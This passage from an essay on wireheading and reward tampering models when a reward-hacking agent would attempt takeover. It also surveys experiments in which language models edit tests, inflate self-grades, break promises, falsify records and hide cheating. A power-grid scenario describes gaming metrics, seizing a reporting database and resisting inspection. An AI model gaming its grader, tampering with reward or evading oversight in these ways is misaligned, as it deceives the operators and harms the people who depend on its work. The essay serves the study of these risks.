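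With discount factor γ, leaving things as they are is worth 1/(1 − γ(1 − h)), because the hack has to survive each step for the next reward to arrive. Trying to take control is worth p/(1 − γ). The robot therefore prefers to try when

p > (1 − γ)/(1 − γ(1 − h)).

| Discount factor γ | Chance of repair per step, h | Value of a reward of 1 forever | Average steps until repair | Chance of success needed |
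|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 10 | 100 | 0.92 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 100 | 100 | 0.50 |
| 0.999 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 100 | 0.09 |
| 0.999 | 0.0001 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.91 |

An impatient robot with γ = 0.9 cares mostly about the next few dozen steps, when people probably won't have repaired anything, so it needs a 92 percent chance of success before it tries to seize control. With γ = 0.999, the robot cares about rewards long after the likely repair, and a 9 percent chance is enough. But if repair is a hundred times less likely, the same robot needs a 91 percent chance. Patience therefore makes the robot dangerous only if it also expects people to interfere within the time it cares about.

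In this example, repair is as bad for the robot as a failed takeover. The robot would have much less reason to attempt a takeover if it could still earn reward after a repair. Suppose it went back to cleaning and earned 0.5 a step, while a failed takeover still left it with nothing. In the third row of the table, leaving things as they are would then be worth about 545 instead of 91, and a takeover would need about a 55 percent chance of success to be worthwhile, instead of 9 percent.

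The formula compares trying now with never trying, but the robot can also wait. Suppose γ = 0.999 and h = 0.01, and the robot's chance of success is 30 percent now and will be 80 percent in 100 steps. Waiting is then worth about 326, compared with 300 for trying now, even though people will probably undo the hack in the meantime. So a robot that does nothing more after hacking its score may only be waiting for a better chance.

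Cohen expects a weaker agent to avoid obvious tampering because people would shut it down. Bostrom describes an AI that pretends to share its programmers' aims until it is strong enough to stop them interfering. In both cases, the agent behaves well because it is unlikely to get away with misbehaving, and it could stop behaving well once its chances improve.

### Agents with short horizons

An agent that cares only about its next few rewards has little use for lasting control. Some trained models may be this short-sighted. Cohen accepts that his argument fails for a sufficiently short-sighted agent, partly because experiments would use up too much of the time it cares about.

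He finds it hard to imagine an agent taking over the world to increase its reward over the next hour, but it might be able to break the clock that ends the hour. If this would take an hour and a half, designers checking whether the horizon is short enough should ask how quickly an agent could break a clock, not how quickly it could conquer the world.

Cohen has also proposed sealing an agent in a room with the person who gives it reward. The agent can only display text, and it counts only the reward it receives before the door opens. It might still manipulate the person into giving it undeserved reward. But it would have no reason to persuade them to do something for it after they left, since any reward it received then wouldn't count.

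### Capped rewards and limited goals

As the robot in the example shows, limiting the reward per step doesn't remove an agent's incentive to get more steps, but it does make threats more effective. Without a limit, an agent threatened with a penalty of a million points could plan to take over the scoring program and award itself a billion to outweigh it.

Suppose an agent treats a reward of exactly 1 as a success and any other reward as worthless, so it chooses whatever is most likely to earn a 1. If people correctly award a 1 for honest work 97 percent of the time, the agent works honestly when a takeover would have a 90 percent chance of securing a 1, but takes over when that chance is 99 percent. People can therefore make takeover less attractive by scoring honest work more reliably. The limit on rewards has to be built into how the agent makes decisions, because the agent could replace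 a scoring program that awards only zeros and ones with one that awards more.

Bostrom argues that even the seemingly more promising approach of limiting the total reward would leave an agent with something to gain, because an agent that wants ten points could never be completely sure it had them. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to his book, gives the example of an AI that wants only ten paperclips. Once it seems to have made them, checking the count is always worth more to it than stopping. Bostrom imagines a similar AI building a huge computer to look for obscure ways it might have failed.

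This argument assumes that the AI loses nothing by checking. Suppose success is worth 1 and the AI sees a one-in-a-million chance that it has failed. Removing that doubt is worth at most a millionth, so even a very small penalty for each action would make it stop. The designers could also tell it to stop at 95 percent confidence. IEET reports Bostrom's objection that the AI might still reach 95 percent in a way no person would have chosen. That is a fair objection to how the AI pursues its goal, but it doesn't show that the AI would keep expanding afterwards.

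Bostrom also suggested combining a limit with strong impatience. An AI would receive secret number sequences as reward tokens, which it couldn't forge by tampering with its own signal. The first token would give it 99 percent of all the satisfaction it could ever get, the second would give it 99 percent of what remained, and so on. Suppose disobedience would raise its risk of losing the first token from 1 percent to 2 percent. That would lower its expected satisfaction by 0.0099 of the maximum. All the later tokens together are worth only 0.01, and it can expect to get most of that by obeying, so it obeys.

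Bostrom thought that an AI rewarded with secret tokens might not trust people to keep delivering them, and might decide that seizing the supply was less risky. People would also have to be able to tell whether its work was really in their interest. Byrnes adds that the scheme is dated in one respect, because nobody now knows how to simply give an AI a chosen goal. He thinks secret tokens could still work with a system trained to want them, but would be only slightly better than a reward button on a wall.

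An easier way to satisfy the agent would be to let it keep its high score. In the example, a believable promise not to undo the hack lowers *h*, and the fourth row of the table shows how much this can help. But the promise has to hold for as long as the agent cares about the future. At γ = 0.999, with a one in ten thousand risk of repair per step, a takeover is attractive only if it is very likely to work. At the same risk with γ = 0.99999, a reward of 1 forever is worth 100,000, and the required chance of success falls back to about 9 percent.

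Making the agent cautious could help too, but only if it thinks doing nothing is safe. Cohen has designed an agent that judges each plan by the worst outcome that any of its plausible theories predicts. A takeover has never happened before, so at least one theory will probably predict that it goes badly. Suppose the lowest chance of success that any theory gives a takeover is 5 percent. With γ = 0.999, the agent values the attempt at 50. If all its theories put the chance of repair at 1 percent per step, doing nothing is worth 91, so it does nothing. But if one theory puts the chance of repair at 5 percent per step, doing nothing is worth only about 20, so it tries to take control.

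### Theorems about seeking power

The protection argument resembles a broader claim that AI systems with many different goals would all seek power because power is useful for nearly everything. Researchers have tried to support this claim with theorems, but Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, argues that the theorems fall well short of establishing it. Even if power would help an agent reach its goals, the agent might not pursue it far enough to permanently disempower humanity. More money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

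One of the theorems, published by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares in 2015, concerns an agent that can move resources between regions of the universe. Suppose the condition of one region can change the agent's utility by at most *c*. If the agent can gain more than *c* by using that region's resources elsewhere, it won't leave the region alone. Thorstad objects that this gives no reason to expect designers to make the region where people live matter so little to the agent. They could make it matter a great deal, and the agent might then bring resources into it. He also suggests fairly simple fixes, such as limiting how much the agent can gain overall, making it averse to risk, or having it give less weight to acts that people would probably judge catastrophic.

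Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, in a certain sense, most reward functions favour keeping options open. Agents would therefore often avoid being switched off, which removes nearly all their options. Thorstad replies that keeping options open isn't the same as seeking power over people, and that designers don't choose reward functions at random. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* finds that even an agent with random desires would have some bias towards leaving less to chance and towards preserving those desires. This is close to what a wireheading agent would want, but the bias needn't be strong enough to make it attempt a takeover.

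These objections matter less for a pure reward maximiser, because the protection argument concerns one particular goal and doesn't have to show that most goals lead to power. This agent cares about people only insofar as they affect its reward signal, so apart from that effect *c* is zero. Thorstad finds it plausible, but unsurprising, that an agent with no concern for humanity would treat people badly.

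His doubts are more convincing about whether anyone will build such an agent. He thinks the theorems describe systems clever enough to defeat humanity but too simple to understand or care about the reasons not to. A trained system might instead have many goals, and even a moderate concern for people could change its decision. If the robot in the third row of the table counted the harm from attempting a takeover as a loss of 500 points, it would need a 59 percent chance of success instead of 9 percent.

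This concern for people has to be part of what the agent itself wants. Designers can't produce it just by putting people's welfare into the reward function, because a reward maximiser could replace that function or feed it false information, as it would with any other. Cohen dislikes the term "specification gaming" for a similar reason, because it suggests that a more carefully written reward would solve the problem. In his example, the magic box already measures the right thing, and the agent still prefers the piece of paper.

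### An agent with nothing to protect

The protection argument applies to an agent that has seized its reward channel, because the agent still values its signal and people can still take that signal away. It doesn't apply to a robot that has rewritten its planner to rate every future equally. Nothing people do can lower that rating, so *h* is 0 in the formula. The chance of success needed becomes (1 − γ)/(1 − γ) = 1, which means even an attempt that was certain to succeed would be no better than doing nothing.

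If only the steps before shutdown count toward the new goal, the calculation is the same as for the robot that hacked its score, with *h* as the chance that someone switches the system off.

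## What experiments on real systems have found

The arguments so far concern idealised agents, but experimenters have also tested real systems, from simple programs in mazes to large language models. They have learned much more about when a system tampers with its reward than about what it does afterwards.

### Simple agents in simple worlds

The software demonstration *AIXIjs* includes a small wireheading test. A planning agent searches a maze for a dispenser that gives a reward three times in four. Another tile lets the agent alter its own senses so that every later observation comes with a reward of about 10<sup>16</sup>, the largest whole number the program can safely handle. The agent plans six steps ahead, so it searches for the dispenser until the special tile is within six steps, then goes straight to the tile. After that it does nothing useful, because every action brings the same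 huge reward.

The design of the maze guarantees this result, so it gives little support to the view that a wireheading system would be inert. Nobody in the maze can restore the agent's senses, and the reward stays at its maximum whatever the agent does. The experiment therefore doesn't test how the agent would behave if someone might undo the change.

In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built a set of gridworlds to test learning agents for unsafe behaviour. In one of them, an agent waters tomatoes by walking over them, and each tomato has a 3 percent chance of drying out at every step. The agent's reward is the number of tomatoes that look watered. One square contains a bucket, and an agent that puts the bucket over its head sees every tomato as watered. A second score, hidden from the agent, counts the tomatoes that are actually watered. The paper classifies this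 behaviour as reward gaming, but Everitt and colleagues would call it input tampering because the agent interferes with its own view of the garden.

Another of these worlds lets the agent damage itself. Reaching the gold gives 50 points and ends the episode, each step subtracts 1 point, and drinking a flask of whisky on the way gives 5. After drinking, the agent moves randomly most of the time. Suppose a sober agent reaches the gold in 6 steps and a drunk one in 40. Leaving the whisky then gives 50 − 6 = 44 points, while drinking it gives 5 + 50 − 40 = 15. Q-learning's estimate leaves out the change in the agent's later behaviour, so it puts drinking at 5 + 50 − 6 = 49 points and the agent drinks. An agent trained with SARSA, which accounts for the change, learns that drinking lowers its score.

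Leike and colleagues trained two programs, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps in each world. With some tuning, both learned to collect the visible reward quite well, but they did badly on the hidden score in the worlds where it differed from the reward. This was expected, because neither program could tell that the bucket was a trick rather than, say, a switch for a sprinkler. The result confirms that an ordinary learner will tamper if it finds out how and tampering increases its reward. We can learn little from it about systems that could understand what the bucket does.

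### Language models in the same worlds

Language models might do better, because they know what tomatoes and buckets are. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) had four models play text versions of the gridworlds with no training on the tasks. At each turn, a model received the grid as symbols and chose a move. The researchers didn't explain the goal or the scoring in the prompt, partly so that the models wouldn't recognise a published safety test and imitate the right answer.

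In the tomato garden, the models scored as follows:

| Model | Score for tomatoes that looked watered | Score for tomatoes that were watered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.7 | 3.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 13.3 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.8 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Three of the four models had a higher apparent score than true score, so they must have spent some time in the bucket. But their apparent scores were below the highest possible, which Çağatan and Zhao put at roughly 55. They inferred that figure from the 2017 experiments, which ran for twice as many steps. A model that hasn't been told its task may also step into the bucket while exploring.

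Çağatan and Zhao tested whether the missing instructions explained such failures, but only in a version of the boat race. When they told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9.1 to 22.0. Qwen3-235B-Thinking had reached 48.4 without instructions. Unclear instructions therefore accounted for much of the Instruct model's failure, but probably not all of it. Nobody ran the same test in the tomato garden, which would have shown whether a model told that its job is to water tomatoes still uses the bucket.

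All four models did well in the whisky world, scoring between 43.8 and 47.9 against an estimated maximum of about 45. This suggests that they mostly avoided impairing themselves. But drinking the whisky adds 5 points to the score, so a high score doesn't prove that a model avoided it.

A model can also get a good safety score because it misunderstands the test. In another of the worlds, a tile on the way to the goal may switch the agent off, and pressing a button disables the tile. Qwen3-235B-Thinking got an almost perfect safety score because it didn't resist being switched off. But its written reasoning showed that it mistook the tile for an object to collect, and when the tile stopped it, it concluded that it had picked the object up. A model that accepts shutdown because of this mistake might behave differently once it understood the tile.

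Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion weights, on the visible reward. The training method compares several attempts at the same task and makes the model more likely to repeat what the better ones did. Before training, the models scored near the bottom on both measures. After training, the models with 7 and 14 billion weights scored about 22 on the visible measure and near 0 on the hidden one in the boat race, because they had learned to step back and forth over one square. Longer memory, prompts that encouraged exploration and more precise credit for single steps all failed to prevent this kind of result.

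The models got stuck because they were competent enough to spot the nearest source of reward at once. Nearly every attempt used it, so the training had no better attempt to reinforce. Turner had hoped that a capable agent would explore selectively and so might never try the reward button. In these runs, selective exploration instead kept the models from trying the intended route. The training runs left out the tomato garden, so they covered gaming but not tampering. We don't yet know whether the same training would send a model to the bucket more often.

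### Models that grade themselves

A more direct test gives a model control of its own reward. Africa and Ting first prove that an ideal agent would use it. Suppose giving itself full marks always pays 1, and honest work pays at most *r*, which is less than 1. Inflating the grade at every step is worth 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. Working honestly once and inflating the grade ever after is worth at most r + γ/(1 − γ). The difference is at least

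1/(1 − γ) − γ/(1 − γ) − r = 1 − r,

which is positive for every γ. The parcel-sorting robot needed some patience to wirehead, because its control panel was three steps away. A model that grades itself can tamper immediately, so even an agent that cared only about its next reward would do it.

They then trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: simple arithmetic, judging whether a film review was positive, and summarising a news article in one sentence. Each run lasted 500 rounds under one of three conditions. In the control condition, an outside measure of accuracy set the reward. In the "honest" condition, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade had no effect on training. In the "selfgrade" condition, the model's grade was its reward. The last two conditions used identical prompts, so any difference between them must come from the link between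 grade and reward.

When a model's grade for its own work was its reward, models overrated their summaries by about 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the grade had no effect, they still overrated them by about 0.55. The link to reward added about 0.37, and the rest was ordinary overconfidence. The 0.55 may overstate that overconfidence, because accuracy was measured by how many words a summary shared with a reference summary, and a good summary can use different words. On film reviews, where answers are plainly right or wrong, models overrated themselves by only about 0.20 when the grade was the reward, and hardly at all when it had no effect.

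The Llama model's summaries also got worse. It graded them at about 0.95, but its accuracy was about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the control condition. Africa and Ting describe this as mostly abandoning the task. But in the selfgrade condition, summary quality did not affect the reward, so nothing in the training kept the summaries good. Mistral still got 75 percent of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting suggest that a capable model may treat the task and the grade as two sources of reward that add together, but correct answers earned Mistral no extra reward, so it may simply have kept an ability it already had.

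This is the simplest form of tampering, because the model writes its own reward signal without having to get around any safeguard. The models didn't have to want reward or understand where it came from. Their grades varied, and training reinforced the higher ones. So the experiment shows that reward under a model's control will shape its behaviour, but not that the model would seek such control.

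### From gaming to tampering

Developers can avoid letting a model set its own reward, but they can't remove every flaw from their scoring rules. If learning to exploit small flaws makes a model more willing to tamper with its reward, ordinary reward gaming is more serious than it looks.

*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), by Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic, tested whether gaming can lead to tampering. It used a series of tasks that allowed gradually more serious cheating, starting with telling users what they wanted to hear. In the final task, the model had access to a copy of the code that computed its reward. Models that had trained on the earlier tasks rewrote that code in a small minority of attempts, although nobody had trained them to do so. The experiment showed that gaming can lead to tampering, but the researchers had designed the tasks to escalate gradually, and the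 tasks in a real training run may not.

Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025) studied cheating under conditions closer to real training. The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks from the company's own production training. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in tests unrelated to its score, for example by sabotaging code and pretending to share its developers' aims. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable greatly reduced this other misbehavior, even though the model cheated just as much. This suggests that a model learns from the fact that its cheating is forbidden as well as from the cheating itself.

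In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) sort reward hacking into four levels. At the first, a model exaggerates superficial features that raters like, such as length. At the second, it takes shortcuts that reach the right answer without the right reasoning. At the third, it manipulates the judge that scores it, and at the fourth, it interferes with the tests and records that the score depends on. They argue that models move up these levels as training pressure increases, because each successful shortcut teaches a general strategy of studying the evaluator instead of the task.

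Their explanation starts from the fact that a score contains much less information than the thing it measures. A valid proof and a convincing fake may both get full marks, in which case training rewards them equally. If the fake is easier to produce, training will tend to favour it. This explains gaming well. It is less clear that models have to learn the levels in order, since a coding agent that can edit its tests has access to the last level from the start. Which kind of hacking a model learns probably depends as much on what it can modify as on how it has cheated before.

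### Measuring whether a model cares about its grader

A model that cheats may have learned a few tricks, or it may have learned a general tendency to do whatever its grader scores highly. Researchers call the second kind of model a *reward-seeker*. Its behaviour depends on what it predicts its grader will reward. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeker looks just like a well-behaved model.

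Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, separate the two by changing what a model believes about its grader. The method works as follows:

1. The researchers pick a choice with no right answer, such as whether a program builds a list with a loop or with a more compact expression called a comprehension.
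2. They pick two parties who might care about it, such as the grader and the users.
3. They generate thousands of fictional articles, memos and manuals in which the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops. The documents say nothing about how AI models respond.
4. They train one copy of the model on these documents, so that it comes to believe them. They train another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
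5. They give both copies the same programming tasks and count how often each uses comprehensions.

The measure of reward-seeking is the difference between the two copies:

R(grader wants comprehensions, users want loops) − R(grader wants loops, users want comprehensions),

where R is the share of answers that use comprehensions. A large positive number means the model sides with the grader. A negative one means it sides with the users.

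Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would be much simpler, but models often recognise that the conflict is a test. In some trials, a model did so and sided with the users because it expected the real graders to reward that. Its reward seeking would then look like loyalty to users.

The documents need two parties with opposite preferences because models infer one party's preferences from the other's. In an early version with only one party, the researchers used a model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership. It read that European law required comprehensions, inferred that the leadership would want to obey the law, and switched to comprehensions. Similarly, a model that cared only about users might adopt the grader's style because it assumed users liked it too.

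To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, each to please a known party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party for all three versions. On three other sets of tasks, it identified the right party for two versions, but the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader on average. The researchers think that version's training hadn't fully worked. This is plausible, since the original model already favoured the grader, but the result is also a reason to treat the method's absolute numbers with some caution.

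They then applied the method to four snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model. The run was meant only to make the model more capable and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, the grader's influence on the model grew from the early snapshots to the late ones, whether the grader was set against the users, the leadership or European law. Little changed when the grader wasn't one of the two parties, so the model wasn't just becoming more responsive to everything it had read. The increase was clear on some sets of tasks and doubtful on others.

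The most striking result comes from a test of honesty rather than programming style. The model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain tool, then finds that it can't finish the task without that tool. One set of documents said that the grader rewards finished tasks and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other set said that the grader rewards honesty and that the leadership wants finished tasks.

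| Snapshot of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke its promise when the grader was said to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The low figure of 9 percent is as worrying as the high one. In that condition, the late snapshot kept its promise even though, according to the documents, the leadership wanted the task finished. It did so because it predicted that the grader would reward honesty, and when it predicted otherwise, it nearly always broke its promise. A second test, in which the model could finish its work only by falsifying a report, produced the same pattern.

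The late snapshot had also broken its promise about 87 percent of the time before it read any documents. One explanation is that it already assumed the grader wanted finished tasks, so it learned nothing new from documents that said so. The early snapshot broke its promise less often after reading either set. Højmark and colleagues suspect that both sets made honesty more salient to the model, which is one reason to trust the difference between the conditions more than either figure alone.

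These numbers come from snapshots that had no safety training, not from a model that anyone can use, and they cover a single run of one model family. Most of the tasks were short, and the situations in the documents resembled the promise test. The researchers also had to revise the documents many times before the method worked reliably, so finding no reward-seeking in another model might only mean that the documents had failed to convince that model.

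### What cheating does to a model's interest in its grader

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat. The models had practised programming tasks that gave full reward for passing the tests, and they had learned to change the tests. By the earlier definitions for coding agents, this counts as tampering with their reward function.

When gpt-oss-120b's beliefs about the grader changed, the original model's use of comprehensions shifted towards the grader's preference by 33 percentage points on average, compared with 86 points for the version trained to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, training increased the shift from 2 points to 15. Redwood Research had already noticed that gpt-oss-120b learned to cheat faster and reasoned about reward more openly, which fits its larger increase.

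The fictional documents never mentioned changing tests. A model that had learned only to change tests would have had no reason to act on a grader's preference for comprehensions. The increase suggests that training on one kind of tampering can create a broader interest in the grader, at least in some models. This complements the Anthropic experiments, which found that cheating spreads to other bad behaviour but didn't measure this interest separately.

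A reward-seeker in this sense need not be a reward maximiser. A model might value the grader's approval for its own sake, or it might want approval only because a low score would lead its developers to change it. Researchers can't use the method to tell these models apart, since both follow the grader as long as one is present. They could act very differently if they had the chance to take over the grader. The model that values approval for its own sake would gain from fixing its score at the maximum, whereas the other would have achieved its aim once nobody could change it.

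### Released models

Released models have usually had safety training, but signs of the same interest still appear in them or in their training. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of thinking about a grader in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes where neither the prompt nor its written reasoning mentioned one. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic found that suppressing the model's internal representation of a grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward. This is better evidence than the presence of the representation alone, because it means the model was using it.

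Some models also act openly on an interest in how they are scored. Højmark and colleagues describe an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that the group METR ran before the model's release in 2026. The model tried to extract information about a task's hidden tests, directing its effort at the scoring instead of the task. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in this model than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software.

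A cheating rate doesn't distinguish gaming from tampering, and it depends on what the testers count as cheating, which was disputed in Hoang's chess test. The rate also doesn't show whether a model is reward-seeking. A model that strongly seeks its grader's approval will hardly ever cheat in a test if it predicts that the grader will punish cheating. Frequent cheating may come from a narrow habit instead of reward-seeking.

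### Models that can adjust their own state

In all these experiments, the tampering affects something outside the model or a number it reports. A few recent studies let models change their own internal processing. As a language model processes text, large sets of numbers called *activations* pass through its layers. Researchers can steer the model by adding a fixed pattern to its activations, which changes what it writes without changing its weights.

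In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) derived an activation pattern by comparing a model's activations on passages about states such as contentment and relief with its activations on passages about states such as distress and dread. Adding the pattern to the model's activations steers it towards the positive states, and subtracting it steers the model towards the negative ones. In their main experiment, a model described two places with meaningless names, and the researchers steered it only during its turns in one of them. They then turned the steering off and had the model choose where to continue. Five of the seven models tended to choose a place associated with positive steering and avoid one associated with negative steering, even when the visible text was the same in every condition.

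They then gave one model, OLMo-2-32B, control of the steering, a setup they link to a simple form of wireheading. The model first wrote two replies normally and two under an "adjustment" that nobody explained to it. After that, it had eight chances to use two tools, one that applied the adjustment to its next reply and one that cleared it. The researchers ran 200 conversations in each condition and used random patterns of the same strength for comparison.

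The model rarely chose the positive state. After receiving it at full strength, the model applied it at the first opportunity in 13.5 percent of conversations. Models that had received no adjustment tried the same tool in 10 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. By contrast, when the researchers imposed the negative state at full strength, the model removed it on about 35 percent of turns. It removed the half-strength version on about 21 percent, random patterns on about 7 percent and positive ones on 4 to 5 percent.

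Olds's first rat came back sooner after its second pulse of current, while this model mostly didn't return to the tool. But the comparison favours the rat, because the current strengthened whatever the rat had just done. The model's weights stayed fixed, so the positive state couldn't train it to use the tool again. It could only choose to, based on two replies written under an unexplained adjustment. The positive pattern also isn't reward, since turning it on raises no score, and nobody knows whether it is related to the model's aims.

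The removals are harder to dismiss, because they increased with the strength of the negative state and random patterns produced them far less often. Still, they don't prove that the model wanted relief. A model steered towards distress may produce the kind of text in which someone tries to fix a problem, and using a reset tool fits that text well. In a related test on three models, steering affected a model's choice of place about as much when the visitor in the text was a woman called Maya as when it was the model itself. Berg and Kaiser conclude that the model mostly treats the state as a quality of the place rather than a memory of how it felt.

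In an experiment by Black and Bloom, two Qwen models could apply patterns for calm, anxiety, focus or creativity to themselves. The models didn't usually do so while working, but they sometimes did when a simulated user kept rejecting their work. This again looks more like a response to trouble than the pursuit of a pleasant state.

*The Pain Axis* (Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, 2026) gives a reason to be careful with all such results. It reports a pattern in 25 models that responds to harm aimed at the model. The researchers steered models into this pain-like state and offered them buttons, an idea taken from experiments in which injured animals give themselves painkillers. Steered Qwen 2.5 models pressed buttons that would supposedly delete a user's photos, another model's weights or their own weights in 51 to 94 percent of trials, compared with 0 to 5 percent without steering.

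The models pressed buttons that offered them nothing, as well as one that deleted their own weights, which makes the presses harder to interpret as attempts to escape. When the version with 32 billion weights had to choose between a harmful and a harmless deletion, it chose the harmful one 94 percent of the time. Tagliabue and colleagues conclude that the steering mainly disrupted the models' usual avoidance of harm. That explanation doesn't apply directly to Berg and Kaiser's experiment, where the useful button was harmless. But Tagliabue and colleagues' results do show that a steered model can press a button for reasons unrelated to what the button would do for it.

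Other researchers have looked for inputs that put a model in a state it prefers, which might work like a drug for a language model. In the Center for AI Safety's work on AI wellbeing, Ren and colleagues used a search program that generates inputs and scores them by the model's own choices between alternatives. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a reversed version, which looks for the states a model likes least, to test whether AI agents asked to build such a search add any protections for the model that receives the inputs. In these searches a person or another program supplies the input, as when an experimenter switches on the current in a rat that has no lever, so they don't show whether a model would seek out the input for itself.

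No published experiment seems to have given a language model a working tool for rewriting its own weights or preferences and observed what the model did with it. The buttons in the pain study were only described as deleting weights, and the steering tools changed a model's state for one reply at a time. There is therefore no direct evidence about whether a language model would alter its own goal, or whether it would refuse for the reason a present-function agent does.

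### After the tampering

The two arguments differ on what a system does once it has secured its reward, and this is the question with the least evidence. The agent in *AIXIjs* became indifferent to everything, and Metoyer's agents wandered about their grid after resetting their needs, but neither experiment included anyone who could interfere with the agents. The language models that inflated their grades or changed their tests stopped after finishing the task because the episode ended there. None of these systems had to choose whether to defend a hacked score.

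A suitable experiment would let a model raise its score by tampering, tell it that someone was about to restore the original scoring, and give it the time and means to respond. Even then, a model that did nothing might be content, might not care about later episodes, or might recognize that it was being tested. The short tasks used so far also give a model little opportunity for the patience that makes protecting a reward worthwhile. A released model normally receives no reward, so a test during training can't show what a reward-seeking model would do for a customer when it believes nobody is grading it.

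## What could go wrong when such a system is deployed

The most obvious risk of deploying a wireheading system is that it won't do its work. Metoyer found that agents did worse at the task when they had a measure of satisfaction they could reset themselves than when they had no such measure. If a system like that counted stock in a shop, the owner could replace it. The failure would matter far more if the system ran something that can't go unattended for long, such as a power grid.

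### Three failures on one power grid

Suppose an AI agent runs the electricity network in one region. It opens and closes switches, schedules repairs, and buys power from outside when local power stations can't meet demand. Customers' meters report power cuts to a database. The agent's reward falls with every pound it spends and every minute of power cut that the database records. The database leaves out any cut shorter than three minutes, to ignore brief flickers.

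The agent could game this metric. On a cold evening when power is short, it could cut off each street in turn for two minutes instead of buying more power. The database would correctly record nothing. Customers would notice straight away, but managers who read only the monthly figures would see an excellent record. A more capable agent could find loopholes that even customers wouldn't notice, such as putting off repairs when the delay wouldn't cause a power cut until the following year.

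*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) uses the term "societal hacking" for when a model obeys the wording of a rule but defeats its purpose. Models trained with reinforcement learning did this in simulated institutions, and safeguards based on refusal and self-criticism didn't stop them.

The agent could instead take control of the channel that reports the metric by breaking into the database and making it record no power cuts. It would then gain nothing by keeping the power on, and it could save money by cancelling repairs. But angry customers might lead someone to check the database, so the agent would have a reason to keep the network running fairly well unless it could stop an inspection. The harm might stay small until the agent's chance of successfully resisting people was high enough to make a takeover worth the risk, and then rise steeply.

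Finally, the agent could rewrite its planner to rate every state of the network equally. All its actions would then be tied, and what it did would depend on how its program breaks ties. If it picks the first action on its list, and that action is to wait, the lights stay on until demand changes or a line fails. If it picks at random, it opens and closes switches at random, which could be worse than doing nothing. Either way, the operators would probably notice quickly, and the agent would have no reason to resist when they took over.

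A more capable indifferent agent wouldn't be much more dangerous in itself. But its owners might have given it a larger network to run, and after some years there might be nobody left in the control room who could run that network by hand.

| What the agent does | Harm | Who would notice | Effect of greater ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games the metric | Many short power cuts, neglected repairs | Customers at first, perhaps nobody if the loophole is subtle | Loopholes become harder to spot |
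| Seizes the reporting channel | Unrecorded blackouts, possibly resistance to repair | Customers and engineers, unless the agent misleads or stops them | Little change until it can resist people, then a steep rise |
| Rates every outcome equally | An unattended network, or random switching | The control room, quickly | Little direct effect, but more people depend on the agent |

This comparison concerns an imagined agent, but researchers have observed models gaming and tampering with their targets in simulated work. In one hospital task from *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), the model Qwen3.6-27B had an incentive to raise patients' satisfaction scores above a target. It edited the patient file several times, raising the lowest scores from 80–84 to 90–93. When ordered to reach the target, the same model honestly reported that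 the scores fell short. The paper suggests that an order can make the conflict between a target and a rule easier to notice.

Training can make such tampering more common. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026), the reward for one task depended on reports about a repair rather than on the repair itself. After training, the reported score was close to its maximum, but the models made less progress on the repair than before. Neither experiment shows that a model would defend its false figures.

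Gaming seems to be much more common than tampering, at least in programming. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tested 44 model versions, which cheated in 1,700 of 2,640 attempts. They wrote a special case into their code in 1,692 of these and changed the test file in only 8. Some models were much more open about the faulty tests than others. Claude Opus 4.8 cheated in 70 percent of its attempts but disclosed the problem with the tests in 77 percent, while GPT-5 cheated every time and never disclosed it.

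Dharna and colleagues suggest that people can rely less on ordinary constraints as systems get better at pursuing a score, but the results for the 44 versions complicate this. Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, cheated in 80 percent of its attempts. Claude Opus 5, released in July, cheated in less than 2 percent, while GPT-5.6 Sol, also released in July, cheated in 97 percent. The three Claude versions released that autumn never cheated. A more capable model can cheat in more ways, but whether it does probably depends heavily on how its developer trained it.

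### When no reward arrives

The agent on the power grid receives reward as it works, but a released language model normally receives none. If training had turned a model into a reward-seeker, it would be seeking reward that never came. The evidence on whether training does this is mixed. OpenAI's o3 came to follow its grader's preferences more closely during training, but vigji (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, 2026) tried to reproduce the effect in the open model Olmo 3 and didn't find it.

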